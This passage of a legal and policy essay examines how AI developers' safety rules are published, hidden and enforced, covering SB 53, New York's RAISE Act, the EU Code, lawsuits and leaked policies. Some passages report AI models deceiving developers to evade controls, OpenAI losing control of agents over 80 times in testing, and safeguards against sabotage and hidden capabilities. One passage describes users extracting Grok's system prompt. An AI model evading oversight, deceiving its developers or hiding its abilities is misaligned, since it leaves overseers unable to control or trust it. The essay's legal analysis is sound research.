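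Consumers cannot sue under the federal statute themselves. State laws give them some options, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, under which people who lost money can seek restitution or an injunction. A subscriber who claims to have been deceived must generally identify a statement they relied on. Someone who chose a chatbot because of its published safety promises might have a claim for the subscription fee, but would find it hard to show that they would have chosen a different one without those promises.

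### People whom a product has harmed

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that it owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused their injury. They don't need to have read the company's rules. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects claims over harm caused by its models. An unpublished rule can be powerful evidence in such a case, because a company that required a precaution and then skipped it will struggle to argue that it hadn't thought of the precaution.

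California courts have long let juries hear evidence of an organisation's internal rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that police rules on emergency driving could help show what reasonable care required. Breaking such a rule is not automatically negligent, since an organisation may demand more of its staff than the law does.

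The Minnesota Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), refusing to admit a streetcar company's private rules. It worried that the more careful a company was in writing its rules, the worse off it would be in court. AI developers face the same problem. Suppose that reasonable care requires one round of tests before launch, and a cautious company requires three. If it skips the third and somebody is hurt, the jury hears that the company broke its own safety rule, whereas a competitor that planned only one round would have broken no rule. The cautious company's lawyers may therefore advise it to require one round and call the other two "recommended", or to leave them out of the written policy.

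The incentive has limits. A jury can also find a company negligent for having no sensible procedure, and directors need some written system to defend themselves against a claim like the one in *Marchand*. Federal courts generally exclude safety measures taken after an accident as proof of negligence, so a company can tighten its rules after an injury without the change being used to prove it was negligent. The greatest temptation is probably to weaken the wording of ambitious rules before anything has gone wrong. A court could reduce the problem by telling the jury clearly that an internal rule may exceed what the law requires, but jurors may still remember the breach better than the instruction.

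One AI case already relies heavily on a developer's rules for its model. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their amended complaint, filed that October, alleged that OpenAI had weakened its instructions on how ChatGPT should respond to people who talk about self-harm. According to the family, the 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse, while the May 2024 version required it to stay in the conversation and offer support. They argued that OpenAI made this change to keep users engaged. OpenAI has disputed responsibility for the death.

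The family could quote these guidelines because OpenAI had published them. If they had been internal, the family would have had to begin with the conversations on their son's phone and try to obtain the instructions through the lawsuit. Publication helped them state their case early, although it was not legally necessary. The change of wording has an innocent explanation, since a flat refusal may be a poor response to someone in distress. A court would therefore still have to decide whether the new instruction was reasonable.

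### Attorneys general and the OpenAI Charter

Former OpenAI employees have said the company's leaders presented one of its commitments to them as legally binding. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, said leaders repeatedly told employees that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. "They claimed this was a legally binding promise," he told reporters in April 2025, according to NBC Los Angeles. He said they also claimed that the promise was in the company's Charter and that its corporate structure enforced it.

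The OpenAI Charter, a public statement of principles from 2018, does not have the same legal force as a corporate charter, the founding document that a company files with the state. OpenAI's founding document gave it the charitable purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than private gain. Directors of a charity have a legal duty to pursue its purpose. A statement of principles on a website does not create such a duty by itself, though it may help a court interpret the purpose.

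Hilton's account still has some support. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that all investors and employees signed agreements under which its obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. Staff could reasonably conclude that the Charter was part of a binding arrangement. But such an agreement does not necessarily entitle an employee to sue when leaders neglect OpenAI's mission. It may only prevent the employee from complaining about lost profits.

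The state attorney general generally enforces a charity's duties on behalf of the public. Hilton and other critics therefore wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in April 2025, asking them to stop OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's control. They argued that the plan would betray the nonprofit's charitable purpose. OpenAI replied that the change would strengthen the nonprofit and help the public benefit from AI. In May it dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

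The two attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring in October 2025, after OpenAI had given them undertakings. Delaware set out its terms in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require further precautions and halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also give notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

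A company could otherwise have kept most of these arrangements in internal policies that its board could quietly repeal. If OpenAI disbanded the safety committee now, an attorney general could ask a court to order the company to restore it. No attorney general has the same supervisory power over Anthropic, which is not a charity.

The undertakings mostly settle who decides and which interests the decision-makers may consider. They don't specify how dangerous a model must be before the committee should stop it. If the committee reviewed a risky model and honestly judged the danger acceptable, an attorney general would have little to enforce. Outsiders would also have trouble learning how the committee reached its view. Attorneys general have many other cases, and former employees can send them evidence but cannot make them sue.

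The leaders whom Hilton described were therefore partly right. The charitable purpose was legally binding, but employees could not enforce it themselves, and probably not every promise in the Charter had the same force. For example, the Charter says that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. To enforce that promise, someone would probably have to persuade an attorney general that breaking it meant abandoning the charity's purpose.

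### Who can sue, and for what

The table shows the usual position under US law. In every row except the last, the likely remedy is much weaker than an order to follow the internal rule.

| Claimant | Legal route | Does the commitment have to be public? | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Contract, or reliance on a promise | No, but the employee must have known of it | Money for the employee's own loss |
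| Recruit | Fraudulent promise | No, but the recruit must have heard and believed it | Damages |
| Shareholder | Directors' duty of oversight | No; board records matter more | Damages paid to the company |
| Investor | Securities fraud | No, but there must usually be a misleading public statement | Damages for the fall in the shares' value |
| FTC | Deception | No, but there must usually be a misleading message to consumers | An order, with penalties if the company breaks it |
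| Consumer | State consumer law | Usually, because the consumer must have relied on it | Restitution or an injunction |
| Injured person | Negligence | No; an internal rule can serve as evidence | Damages for the injury |
| State attorney general | Charity law and formal undertakings | No, but the attorney general must know of it | A court order to comply |

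## What AI laws require companies to publish or show to regulators

California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Since January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to sue a developer for breaking a rule in that framework. Hardly anyone else can sue a developer merely for breaking its own safety rule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the act as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties, and the act leaves the content of the rules almost entirely to the companies.

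### Who has to publish what in California

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text. The act applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

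A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of using a model inside the company. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control.

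Many promises AI developers make don't concern the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. The law doesn't require a company to publish a ban on military customers, a promise of computing power to its researchers, or its instructions for how a chatbot should answer someone who mentions suicide.

When a large developer makes a new model available to others, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not have to publish this information for a powerful model that only its own staff use.

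A company may change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore drop a rule on 1 March, act against that rule on 2 March and tell the public on 31 March. Until then, the published framework would still contain the old rule, and the replacement would be an internal-only commitment. The act does not address this interval, so the attorney general might argue that the published version still bound the company. Anthropic's promise to post any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect is stricter than the law.

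### One rule in three places

A large developer might forbid internal use of a new model until it passes a certain test. If a department then uses an untested model for a month, whether the company has broken the law depends on where it wrote the rule down.

| Where the rule is | Who can read it | Is the breach unlawful under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| In the published framework | Everyone | Yes |
| In the framework, but redacted from the public version | The company, and a regulator that obtains the full text | Probably |
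| In a separate internal document | The company | Usually not |

If the rule is in the published framework, the attorney general alone can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The company may commit a further violation if it announces that it followed its framework, because the act bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly misread its own rule might therefore escape a penalty for saying it had complied, but the act has no such exception for failing to comply.

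A company may redact its framework only as far as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. A redacted rule is still part of the framework, so the company presumably still has to follow it, though no court seems to have decided this. The details of a test might be a legitimate secret if knowing them would help someone train a model to pass, but it would be much harder to justify hiding the fact that a test comes first.

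Moving the rule to a separate internal document gives the company the most freedom, but its public statements can still constrain it. If the published framework promises that staff will follow "our internal testing standard", breaking the standard may also break the framework. If the company tells the public that it tests every model before internal use but skips the tests for one, that statement is false.

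The attorney general could also argue that the separate document was always part of the framework and that the company should have published it. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. The company would reply that it must describe its approach but need not publish every manual. That seems the better reading for most manuals. It is less convincing for the one rule that determines whether a possibly dangerous model goes into use, because the framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally".

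Anthropic sets out its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy may not count as a breach of the framework enforceable under SB 53, even though both are public. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to the policy's statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Such contracts can be confidential, so outsiders might not know that one had overridden a duty in the company's framework.

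### What California sees and the public does not

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state's public-records law does not apply to these summaries, and the office may show them only to staff with a specific need. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators removed the assessments from what developers must disclose publicly in late amendments. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

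A summary may not let an official check whether a particular test took place, but the company takes a legal risk if it misdescribes its practice. The ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also covers non-public statements.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most types of incident count only if somebody is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. The definition also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would probably have depended on the deception category.

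From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information on these incidents. Readers may therefore learn how many incidents developers reported in total, but not how many each company had.

A regulator is most likely to learn about a skipped test from staff. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee with authority to investigate. The act does not protect reports to newspapers. It also does not cover contractors, whom the late amendments removed.

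To be protected under SB 53, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the published framework requires a test, a safety tester needs only reasonable cause to believe that somebody skipped it. If the requirement is in a separate manual, the tester probably needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic risk, which is much harder to establish from one missing test result. An engineer who only runs the model may not count as a protected employee under SB 53, but an older California statute protects employees in general when they report violations of law.

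If a protected employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the act requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors receive the reports every quarter, but a report is not shared with anyone accused in it. At Anthropic, the officer who approves launches also receives most reports of breaches. The exclusion would partly fix this weakness, but only if the employee knows whom to accuse.

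### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

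OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law and that the group had misread the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability.

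If high cyber risk alone triggers the safeguards, and OpenAI didn't apply them, it broke its framework regardless of the autonomy test results. If the framework also requires long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI broke it depends on those tests, and OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. This is reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of a threshold that nobody has defined exactly.

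Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the framework did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have admitted its failure or updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project similarly said that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt first. The argument that OpenAI should have acted before the release seems the strongest part of the criticism, because SB 53 makes it easy to amend a framework. OpenAI could have added the autonomy condition and published its reasons. Instead, it presented the condition as what it had meant all along, which avoided having to defend it as a change.

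It is hard to predict how a court would choose between the two readings. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract. Judges are also reluctant to penalise anyone under an unclear rule. The legislature told courts to construe the act liberally but did not say how to construe a document that a company has written.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint seems to have become public since. California also does not appear to have announced a penalty against any company under SB 53.

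### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law also covers practices that another statute makes unlawful, so a breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case.

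California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it was testing its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The attorney general is therefore using OpenAI's unpublished rules against it, although the alleged breach matters mainly because it contradicts what the company told the public. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants court orders and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The state would have to prove 400 violations against a single defendant to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

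No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found, CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The investigation before the suit showed that a regulator may get little information by asking. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for information about cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company answered the office's subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office still does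 not know the full scope of the problem. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and the office made this public in the complaint.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York cannot yet enforce its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it uses the same computing threshold as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth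 of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York will also have a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Pozza and colleagues note that the office can make rules. In California, a company largely decides what the terms in its own framework mean. If the New York office uses this power broadly, it could define some of those terms for every developer, and a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex would then be about the state's wording.

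Illinois also has a measure, Senate Bill 315. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists Illinois, California and New York among the states that have enacted AI safeguards.

Companies disclose more to the regulator in the European Union than in California, but less to the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for such models. Most large developers signed it, but Meta declined. Under the code, companies whose models could pose systemic risks must send their full, unredacted safety framework to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, within five business days of confirming it. They have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce those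 risks, and they can leave out sensitive material.

If test X appeared only in the full framework, an EU official could compare the rule with the company's report on the model. In California, the same passage would stay in the company's files until someone had a reason to ask for it. But journalists and researchers in California can read most of a framework themselves, while those in Europe depend on the AI Office to notice a problem. Neither system would automatically reveal a rule that the company kept out of its framework.

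The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission could impose fines from August 2026, though there is no sign yet that it has. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence.

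OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let signatories of the Code give Californians only the European summary. The enacted law has no such exemption. A federal standard can replace California's only for incident reports, and only if the state has approved it.

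### Anthropic's draft federal bill

A federal law could override much of this. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately among members of Congress, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that the draft was its own. According to Business Today, the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and critical incident reporting.

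It would replace them with federal duties. Developers would have to establish safety frameworks, publish a report on each new model, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators registered with the department would assess the companies periodically. The companies could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic would have to report it within 72 hours. To stop the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

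If the federal law did not also penalise a company for breaking its own framework, a rule like test X would still be public, but a state could no longer do much about a breach.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of giving up important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. He thought the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government being unable to enforce them against anyone. He had not yet read the bill and relied partly on people who had. One of them, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

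Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker in some important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced that summer. That bill would give regulators much more power to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

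An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a way for the government to "block or deter dangerous deployments" and said it would require companies to test their models, publish the findings, undergo independent evaluation and maintain strong security. In June, the company had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law, which the critics deny. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that Anthropic had also supported SB 53 in September 2025, saying it preferred federal rules but AI would not wait for Washington.

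When Anthropic confirmed the draft, Congress was out of session until after the November elections. Mowshowitz feared that supporters would try to pass it in the weeks before the new Congress took office.

### Whether the law rewards vague rules

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own rules, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to write rules that are hard to break. For example, a careful developer might write that no employee will use a new model until it passes test X, while a less careful one might write that it considers test results, as appropriate, before extensive internal use. If both skip test X, the first has broken its framework, but the second can say that a manager looked at other results and found them good enough. The Minnesota Supreme Court had the same worry about the streetcar company's rules.

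According to Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, the act requires a company only to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, change it when necessary and not violate it. He was criticizing OpenAI, since failing such an easy test would be embarrassing, but his description also shows how much a company can lower its own legal risk through the way it writes its plan.

The $1 million fine alone seems too small to have much effect on how companies draft their rules. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the heaviest duties cover, takes in that much in less than a day. It would be unlikely to weaken a useful rule or delay a launch to avoid the fine. But if a court counted every day of forbidden use as a separate violation, which the act neither requires nor rules out, a month's use of an untested model could lead to $30 million in fines.

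The act also limits vagueness a little by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover. A framework that omits the company's danger thresholds would be incomplete, and publishing an incomplete framework is a violation. But no California agency has to approve the framework, and the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a framework can cover all ten and still commit the company to almost nothing.

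Defenders of this kind of law can argue that a vague published rule is better than what companies might choose without the law. In June 2025, Anthropic and its main rivals were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, but Dario Amodei thought a law might be needed to keep them doing so, because their incentives could change as models became more powerful (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). Publication also lets readers compare a vague framework with a rival's precise one, and a company that replaces a precise rule has to explain why in public. This restrains a company only if its customers, staff or investors care about the difference.

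There is little evidence yet on whether SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic's less rigid policy took effect less than two months after the act, which fits the objection, but Karnofsky began pushing for the change long before the act became law. A fairer test would compare frameworks from before and after the act, both at developers it covers and at those it does not, by counting the rules whose violation an outsider could demonstrate.

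California legislators considered a stronger remedy in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis. The enacted law does not include this requirement. The auditors would have checked whether a company followed its own protocols, so a company with a vague protocol would usually have passed. Rules written by a regulator would deal with vagueness more directly, but they could hold every developer to a bad test, which was Karnofsky's complaint about rigid promises in general. A more modest amendment would let companies keep choosing their own rules but require them to state, for each one, what result counts as a pass and who decides. Critics could then show when a company had chosen an easy test.

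## How unpublished policies become known and what companies then change

SB 53 lets a developer keep many of its rules out of its published framework. The public learns of such a rule only if someone discloses it, a court or official obtains it, or the company decides to publish it. The way a rule becomes public determines how much of its text outsiders see and how far they can trust that text.

### Six routes

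A leaked document is usually the best evidence of a rule's wording. Reporters can quote it and ask the company whether it is genuine, and companies often confirm that it is, as Meta did with its chatbot rules in 2025 and Anthropic did with its draft federal bill. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought that documents like Meta's were some of the best available descriptions of how chatbots can be expected to behave. But a leaked copy may be out of date, and it doesn't show whether staff followed it. Unnamed people's descriptions of a text are much weaker evidence, since the company can dispute wording that nobody else can check. Most early reports about DeepMind's agreement with Google relied on such descriptions.

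Former employees can explain what happened to a rule after the company adopted it, which a copy of the rule would not show. The first-person essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes several months of asking senior people to help hold the company to its existing commitment against supporting killer robots. Nearly all of them declined. But people who resign in protest have usually taken a side, and some have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

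Lawsuits can reveal emails and notes that their writers never expected outsiders to read. In January 2026, internal Meta messages became public in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. According to press reports, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls on the company's chatbots and that Mark Zuckerberg had decided to refuse them. Meta accused the state of picking out misleading passages. Documents from lawsuits are usually authentic, but the public mostly sees the ones that one side thought would help it win, often years after the event.

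Legislators who ask about internal policies tend to get letters rather than the documents themselves. The senators who asked about OpenAI's compute promise received an assurance without figures. Senator Markey, who said Meta had disregarded his 2023 request to keep its chatbots away from minors, repeated it after the company's chatbot rules leaked. Senator Josh Hawley demanded every draft of those rules, but none seems to have become public as a result. A company's lawyers will word such replies carefully, but they have good reason to avoid a plain falsehood, so a definite statement of fact in a reply deserves some weight.

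Users can sometimes extract unpublished text from the model itself. This is easiest with a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation, because the model can copy them. In February 2025 users found that the prompt for xAI's Grok included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and said an employee had added it without approval. Text from a model's training is harder to recover, since the model has to reproduce it from memory and may invent plausible text to fill the gaps.

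Finally, a company may publish a text because keeping it private has become more awkward than disclosing it. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after another unapproved change made the chatbot bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. Readers then get the complete current wording, but they can't tell what the company edited before publishing it unless they have an earlier copy.

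### Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the share of the company's profits they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision embarrassing and said he hadn't known about it. On 22 May Piper published leaked documents that made his claim of ignorance harder to believe. They included April 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, that gave the company holding the staff's equity broad powers to take it back. His signature doesn't prove that he knew,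 because he may not have read every clause. But the documents also showed OpenAI giving some people seven days to sign and warning that a refusal could affect their equity, so the provision had not been forgotten.

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, promising not to cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the ban on criticism, unless OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them in return. Piper later said she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the message, apart from people with these mutual agreements. Those who had signed earlier did not always receive it, but could get a release by asking.

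Some outsiders were still uneasy because several former employees had gone on to assess AI companies' safety or advise on policy, and few of them said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Their silence could mean that they were still bound, had no criticism to make, or preferred to stay out of a controversy. One former employee who had signed thought that enforcing the ban would have made OpenAI look terrible, so the ban mainly worked by affecting what people believed they could say. He added that some signers may not have noticed it. That seems right, and it means nobody can measure how much criticism the agreement prevented.

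On 30 June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote, citing private information, that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign similar secret agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the site within days. He wrote that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said people were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Former employees replied that their agreements were clear and expressly forbade them to mention the agreement.

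McCandlish said Anthropic had realised that the terms conflicted with its mission. If his date is right, Anthropic began removing them nine days after OpenAI released its former staff and four weeks before anybody publicly accused Anthropic. The leak at OpenAI probably prompted Anthropic to change its own unpublished policy.

### What Google DeepMind lets its staff say

Two and a half years later, researchers in London found a similar ban in their contracts with Google DeepMind. On 21 October 2026 the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also just quit, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024.

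International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes what followed, drawing on The Washington Post, which reviewed a contract and interviewed two current employees. Staff checked their own contracts, and dozens of them discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. On 30 October an executive told them that Google would not enforce it against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson said the company had removed the post-employment restriction from its terms for new hires. Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, citing the same Post report, quotes staff who wanted Google to delete the clause from those too.

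British law already limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which means revealing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. The law probably protects an engineer who reveals that a product endangers people's health, but it may not cover one who says that Google should not work for armies, because that is mostly an opinion. One employee doubted that the ban was enforceable and concluded that it must be meant to intimidate people.

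DeepMind also reportedly has a rule against staff discussing the risk of human extinction in public. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the lifetime clause, since nobody appears to have published the rule's wording, its date or who approved it. A complete ban would be hard to reconcile with the public conduct of the company's leaders. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war, and she was discussing the danger openly in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Demis Hassabis, now DeepMind's chairman, has supported Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development.

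A narrower rule is quite possible. For example, junior researchers might need the press office's permission to discuss extinction, and one who was refused might reasonably call that a ban. DeepMind does seem to control what its researchers release. The Next Web (2025) described new internal barriers to publishing research, which were also known only from press reports. For now, though, the rule about extinction is best treated as an unconfirmed claim.

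### Meta's standards for chatbots

Meta's rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out what staff and contractors should accept from the company's chatbots when building and training them. Reuters made it public on 14 August 2025 in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*. Global News carries the full report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

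The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic conversations with a child. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race, so a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write a false article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue. But chatbots had to refuse requests for nude pictures of Taylor Swift, and for one such request the standards suggested a picture of her holding an enormous fish instead. Chatbots also could not encourage users to break the law.

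Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them. It did so after receiving the reporters' questions earlier that month.

The passages are hard to explain as a simple error because, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Stone may have meant that another Meta policy banned such conversations. In that case the company had two contradictory internal rules, and a contractor rating a chatbot's answers would presumably have followed the one with worked examples. According to the standards, they described acceptable answers rather than ideal ones. That distinction is fair for most of the document, but it doesn't justify treating such conversations with children as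 acceptable.

Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages the reporters had asked about, and the company declined to share the updated document. Readers therefore knew the deleted rules in detail but could not check the new ones. At the end of August, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers. The replacement text also leaked a month later, when Business Insider obtained guidelines that contractors were using. These banned romantic roleplay with minors.

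### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ten days later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed the account and some had wanted to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

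This rule was partly public. In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Outsiders did not know the rule's detailed criteria, in particular how specific a threat had to be before reviewers called it imminent.

Canada's minister for AI summoned OpenAI's representatives, and on 26 February the company described its criteria for referring accounts in a letter to him. It said it had made them more flexible because a dangerous user might never mention the target, means and timing of an attack to ChatGPT. It also said it would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. OpenAI wrote that it would have referred the account under the new criteria. The letter suggests that reviewers had previously looked for something close to an explicit plan, which outsiders could not have learned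 from the blog post.

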